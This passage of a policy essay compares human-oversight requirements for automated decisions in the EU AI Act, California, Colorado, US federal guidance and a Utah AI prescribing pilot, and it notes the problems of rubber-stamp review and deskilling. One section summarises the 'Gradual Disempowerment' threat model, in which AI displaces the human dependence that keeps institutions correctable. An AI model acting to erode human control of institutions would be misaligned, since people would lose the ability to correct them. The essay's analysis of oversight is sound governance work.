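Article 14 of the EU's AI Act regulates the AI system more than the person overseeing it. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires suppliers to design high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants, score borrowers or assess claims for public benefits, so that humans can effectively oversee them. The design must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, spot malfunctions, interpret its output, override it in any particular case, stop it safely and "remain aware" of automation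 bias.

People can be aware of a bias and still give in to it. Training did not fully protect the doctors in Pakistan from ChatGPT's errors. A supplier might try to comply by putting a warning on the screen. An inspector could confirm in a minute that the warning exists, but would need something like the European hiring experiment to find out whether it has any effect. Regulators face a dilemma, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), because checklists are cheap but may not show whether oversight works, while experiments with real overseers are expensive.

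The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that matches faces in a crowd to a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, and the Act's logging rules require a record of who they were. But EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check for police, border, migration and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate, and those are some of the settings where a false match could do the most harm.

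Most of these rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as recruitment and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices and lifts. The law firm COBALT says the rules were delayed because technical standards and official guidelines were not ready.

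Once the rules apply, the manufacturer that lets an AI choose which 60 workers to keep will have to comply with them. They won't cover its choice of which factory to close, because the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include running a business.

### California's way out

California's privacy regulator has written a clearer test of human involvement, but uses it to decide when its rules don't apply. The rules cover software that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. For a company to fall outside the rules, a human reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, "review and analyze" it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision (quoted in Faegre Drinker, 2025).

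From 1 January 2027, a company whose reviewers fail that test must tell people about the software in advance, explain its logic on request and usually let them opt out. The company doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a qualified human who can overturn the decision, according to CompliancePoint's *CCPA ADMT, Cybersecurity Audit, and Risk Assessment Rules Finalized*.

Suppose a lender receives 50,000 applications a year and has two reviewers, who each work about 1,700 hours. They have about four minutes per application. If the lender decides that a four-minute review counts as analysis, it doesn't have to send applicants the notice, so the people with the most reason to dispute that may never learn that software was involved.

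An earlier draft from the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) would have covered this lender if its reviewers used the software's score as "a primary factor". StateScoop reported that Governor Gavin Newsom and industry groups then urged the agency not to regulate too heavily. The agency explained in its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* that it had narrowed the rules to focus on riskier uses and make them simpler for businesses to follow. It also dropped one of the few provisions in this area that would have required a senior person to understand what she was signing. Under that provision, an executive would have had to certify that she had reviewed, understood and approved all of the company's risk assessments. An executive now only has to attest, under penalty of perjury, that the company carried them out.

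California's new employment law went through a similar change. Newsom vetoed a first "No Robo Bosses Act" in October 2025 as overly broad, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). Hale's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) reports that he signed its successor, SB 947, a year later. The law bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to fire or discipline workers, and requires human verification when such systems assist with those decisions, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026).

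According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill required an employer that relied mainly on a system's output to have a human conduct "an independent investigation", which could draw on personnel files, the worker's output or witness interviews. The version that passed requires a human to corroborate the output but allows them to use the system's own data, according to the employment law firm CDF Labor Law (2026). If a tracking system reports that a warehouse worker was idle for forty minutes, his manager could check the report against the tracker's log, but the log would not show that he had been helping an injured colleague.

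### Opening the file

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is stricter about health insurance. Software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor, or another health professional competent in the clinical issue, may do so, and they must first consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

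A doctor who signs a batch of denials without opening the files would not comply. Cigna's argument that PxDx is simple code matching, not AI, wouldn't help, because the law covers any "algorithm, or other software tool". Software may still approve care by itself, which makes sense if wrongly refusing treatment does more harm than wrongly paying for it. Requiring a doctor to open the file before each refusal also makes refusals expensive again, as they were before Cigna introduced batches.

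The law leaves out many workers, because their employers pay their medical claims themselves and federal law generally exempts such plans from state insurance rules.

### Colorado's definition

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the most demanding definition of "meaningful human review". It requires a trained person with the authority to approve, change or override the decision. The reviewer must consider the available, relevant primary evidence, have enough information to understand the system's limits and the main factors behind its output, and "not default to the system output". This is close to informed review, though the definition doesn't require that the reviewer have enough time.

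But companies owe people this review only if they ask for it after an adverse decision, and only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A lender could argue that properly reviewing a refused $300 loan would cost more than the loan could earn. This argument is strongest for low-value decisions made in bulk, where reviewers are most tempted to approve decisions without examining them. The state's attorney general must issue rules on these rights by January, and those rules could limit the argument.

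Violations can cost up to $20,000 each, but only the attorney general can enforce the law, according to National Law Review. EPIC, a privacy group, objects that individuals can't sue and that many of the industries likely to use such software are exempt.

### Federal agencies

The main guidance for US agencies is memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025 to replace a Biden-era memo. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both memos to the same decade of advocacy, which helps explain why many of the safeguards survived a change of president.

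The memo covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. It can apply whether or not a human oversees the decision, so an agency can't avoid it by adding a reviewer, as a company can under California's rules. According to National Law Review's summary, agencies must test these systems before using them, assess their impact, train staff, provide for human intervention and offer appeals. Agencies must stop using any system that doesn't comply.

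An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these practices if complying would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer can't delegate that decision to anyone lower down, and the agency must normally publish a summary of the reasons. The memo therefore specifies who must personally decide to waive human oversight, but leaves agencies to work out what the overseer should do. Intelligence agencies and small pilot programs are exempt.

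| Rule | What the reviewer must know | Reviewer's authority | Records | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 14 | The system's limits, how to read its output, the risk of automation bias | Ignore, reverse or stop it | System logs, kept at least six months | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| California privacy rules | How to interpret and use the output | Make or change the decision | Risk assessments | About $2,700 per violation, or $8,000 if intentional |
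| California, SB 1120 | The clinical issue | Make the decision | Software open to state inspection | Fines; a wilful breach is a crime |
| Colorado | The system's limits and main factors | Approve, change or override | Kept for three years | Up to $20,000 per violation |
| US federal memo | Training suited to the system | Intervene | Public list of AI uses, summaries of waivers | Agency must stop using the system |

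The table omits review time because none of these rules sets a minimum. Lawmakers have some reason to avoid one, since cases differ and a reviewer could leave a file open without reading it. Regulators could instead check the payroll to see whether a company employs enough reviewers, which is harder to fake than a policy requiring careful review. Cigna's doctors spent about 100 hours denying 300,000 claims in batches over two months. At ten minutes per claim, the work would have taken 50,000 hours, or more than 140 doctors working full-time for those two months.

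Records matter for the same reason. If agencies keep logs of what reviewers opened and changed, people who challenge a decision can at least ask for them. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026) explains how agencies should decide which AI inputs, outputs and audit trails are federal records.

### Utah's shrinking review

Utah has tried a rule that stops requiring human approval after a set number of patients. A pilot that began in October 2026 lets an AI from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments from a short list of topical products without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026).

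SB 1120 requires a doctor to make every denial, however accurate the software becomes. Utah uses the doctor's approval mainly as a test that the AI can pass. Utah's approach is more honest than keeping a reviewer who no longer reviews anything, and it puts the most human effort where people know least about the system.

The test can miss rare mistakes. If the AI makes a serious mistake with one patient in 100, there is a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) that none of the first 100 patients is affected. By the 500th patient, that chance falls below 1%. But a mistake that affects one patient in 1,000 has about a 61% chance of not occurring in the first 500. These figures also assume that physicians notice every mistake. Doctors can probably accept the risk of missing a rare mistake with acne cream, but not with chemotherapy. A supplier's update could also change the AI after it has passed,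 so the count should restart whenever the model changes substantially.

The method needs many similar decisions with results that doctors can check. A board that approves one merger every three years makes too few decisions to use it.

### Reasons to keep a human, and to stop relying on one

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most far-reaching reason to require human decisions. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. A state that depends on taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has to keep them reasonably content, and they can refuse to cooperate. If AI does their work, that dependence could disappear without anyone seizing power, and people might permanently lose the ability to correct their institutions. The paper discusses mandatory human oversight of critical decisions as one response.

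This argument doesn't depend on humans making better decisions than machines. If a hundred officials must each approve part of a policy, any of them can refuse or call a journalist. But the number of people an institution needs depends on how much work each approval takes. At the pace of Cigna's doctors, one person could have signed all of those denials in two and a half weeks, so requiring only a signature preserves very little of the dependence on people that Kulveit and colleagues want to keep. An institution that needs people only because a statute requires them also has a reason to lobby for the statute's repeal.

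The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that a human in an automated system can absorb the blame for failures she had little power to prevent, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had not been watching the road, but Uber had assigned her to monitor a car that rarely required her to intervene. A law that requires human reviewers without requiring that they have enough time to review decisions could give companies an employee to blame.

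Ben Green would rely on reviewers much less. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies expect, and that they make it easier for governments to adopt faulty tools. He would require an agency to show that an algorithm suits the decision and that any proposed human oversight works, and then to get public approval before using the algorithm. That could have helped in Poland, where officials built their policy choices into the scoring formula before any clerk saw a score.

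A problem with Green's approach is that the agency that wants the tool also writes the justification. The federal memo adopts part of the approach but lets the agency's own officer waive the testing. Colorado is moving away from the approach: its original 2024 law would have required businesses to do impact assessments, but the replacement relies mainly on notices, corrections and review on request. Testing also requires some agreement about what a right answer is, and no such agreement exists for a choice such as the silo dust limit.

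Others would make owners pay for the harm their systems cause. The proposals for AI-run companies would do this through liability and capital requirements. An owner with money at risk can hire as many reviewers as are useful, or none, so lawmakers don't have to guess the number. This works well for the wholesaler with the spoiled fish, who knows what happened and what it cost, but badly for people who never learn that software ranked them or who, as Cigna expected of most patients, won't dispute a small bill.

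O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose designing AI agents to refuse to break the law, at least in high-stakes roles such as government work. Officials can refuse unlawful orders, and a government staffed by software that obeyed every order would lose that protection. Agents that refused unlawful orders would restore some of it, and could check every action faster than any human reviewer could. But the law is often unclear. A federal judge took about 13 months to rule that the humanities grant cancellations were unlawful, and an agent asked to send the cancellation letters would have had to predict that ruling before sending them. Many important executive decisions, such as closing a factory, are also legal, so a law-following AI could still carry them out.

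These proposals suit different decisions. For claims, loans and benefits, testing the system first and making its owner liable would probably protect people better than a hurried reviewer. The case for requiring a human is stronger for the few decisions about what an organisation is for, because there is no correct answer to test a system against and often no victim who can sue.

### Competition

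Careful review costs money that a rival can save by signing faster. Ten minutes from a reviewer who costs $60 an hour adds $10 to each decision. If the software's recommendation costs ten cents, the reviewer accounts for nearly all of the cost, and that share rises as AI gets cheaper. Even when the law requires every company in a market to use human review, those that review carefully are at a disadvantage unless someone checks the quality of the reviews.

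Companies can also look for a more permissive jurisdiction, but this works less well when a rule applies wherever a company operates or its products are used. Colorado's law applies to companies that do business in the state, so a lender can't avoid it by moving its servers to Texas. The EU's AI Act similarly covers foreign suppliers if people use their systems' output in the EU. A company's internal governance generally follows the law of the place where it is incorporated, which its founders choose. The rule that directors must be human is therefore easier to avoid than the rules on individual decisions. If one respectable jurisdiction dropped it, companies could incorporate there and keep their customers elsewhere.

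Lawmakers have mostly been weakening or delaying these requirements. The EU has delayed Article 14, Britain has loosened its rules on automated decisions, and California narrowed its privacy rules before adopting them. Colorado rewrote its law after months of pressure that included federal opposition and a lawsuit, according to Holland & Knight (2026). But California also enacted SB 947 and, around the same time, passed laws that keep licensed health workers in charge of clinical decisions and require public school employees to be human, according to Merchant (2026) in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*. Workers and patients are large groups of voters, and no comparable group is campaigning to make company directors read their board papers.

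Cost alone shouldn't drive humans out of the largest decisions, since a week of a board's time costs little compared with a billion-dollar merger. The pressure to remove humans is greater for decisions a company makes constantly, such as what to charge and how much to order. A rival using AI can revise its own prices and orders every minute, and over a year such decisions may shape a company's strategy more than anything on the board's agenda.

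### Staying good at the job

Even a reviewer with enough time may lose the skill to review well. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation leaves people to handle the rare cases in which the machine fails, while depriving them of the everyday practice they need to do so.

There is some recent evidence of this in medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths. In colonoscopies performed without the AI, doctors found at least one growth 28.4% of the time before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so differences between the patients might explain part of the fall. But the fall happened within months, and the reviewers these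 laws require might approve an AI's output for years.

Colorado requires its reviewers to have training, and a federal agency must train the people who oversee high-impact AI, but no rule in the table requires reviewers to keep practising without the machine. Airports partly address this problem by projecting images of fake weapons onto baggage X-rays to see whether screeners notice. An insurer could add files with known errors to its doctors' queue, and have the doctors decide some cases before seeing the software's answer. This would keep them in practice and measure how many errors they catch, which an override rate can't do. It would also reduce the amount of labour the AI saves.

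Fake cases are harder to use with executives, because nobody can secretly add a fake merger to a board's agenda. Most of today's directors learned to judge a factory closure by first running smaller parts of a business. If AI makes the decisions in those smaller parts, future directors may have the time, information and authority that these laws require, but very little experience of making decisions.
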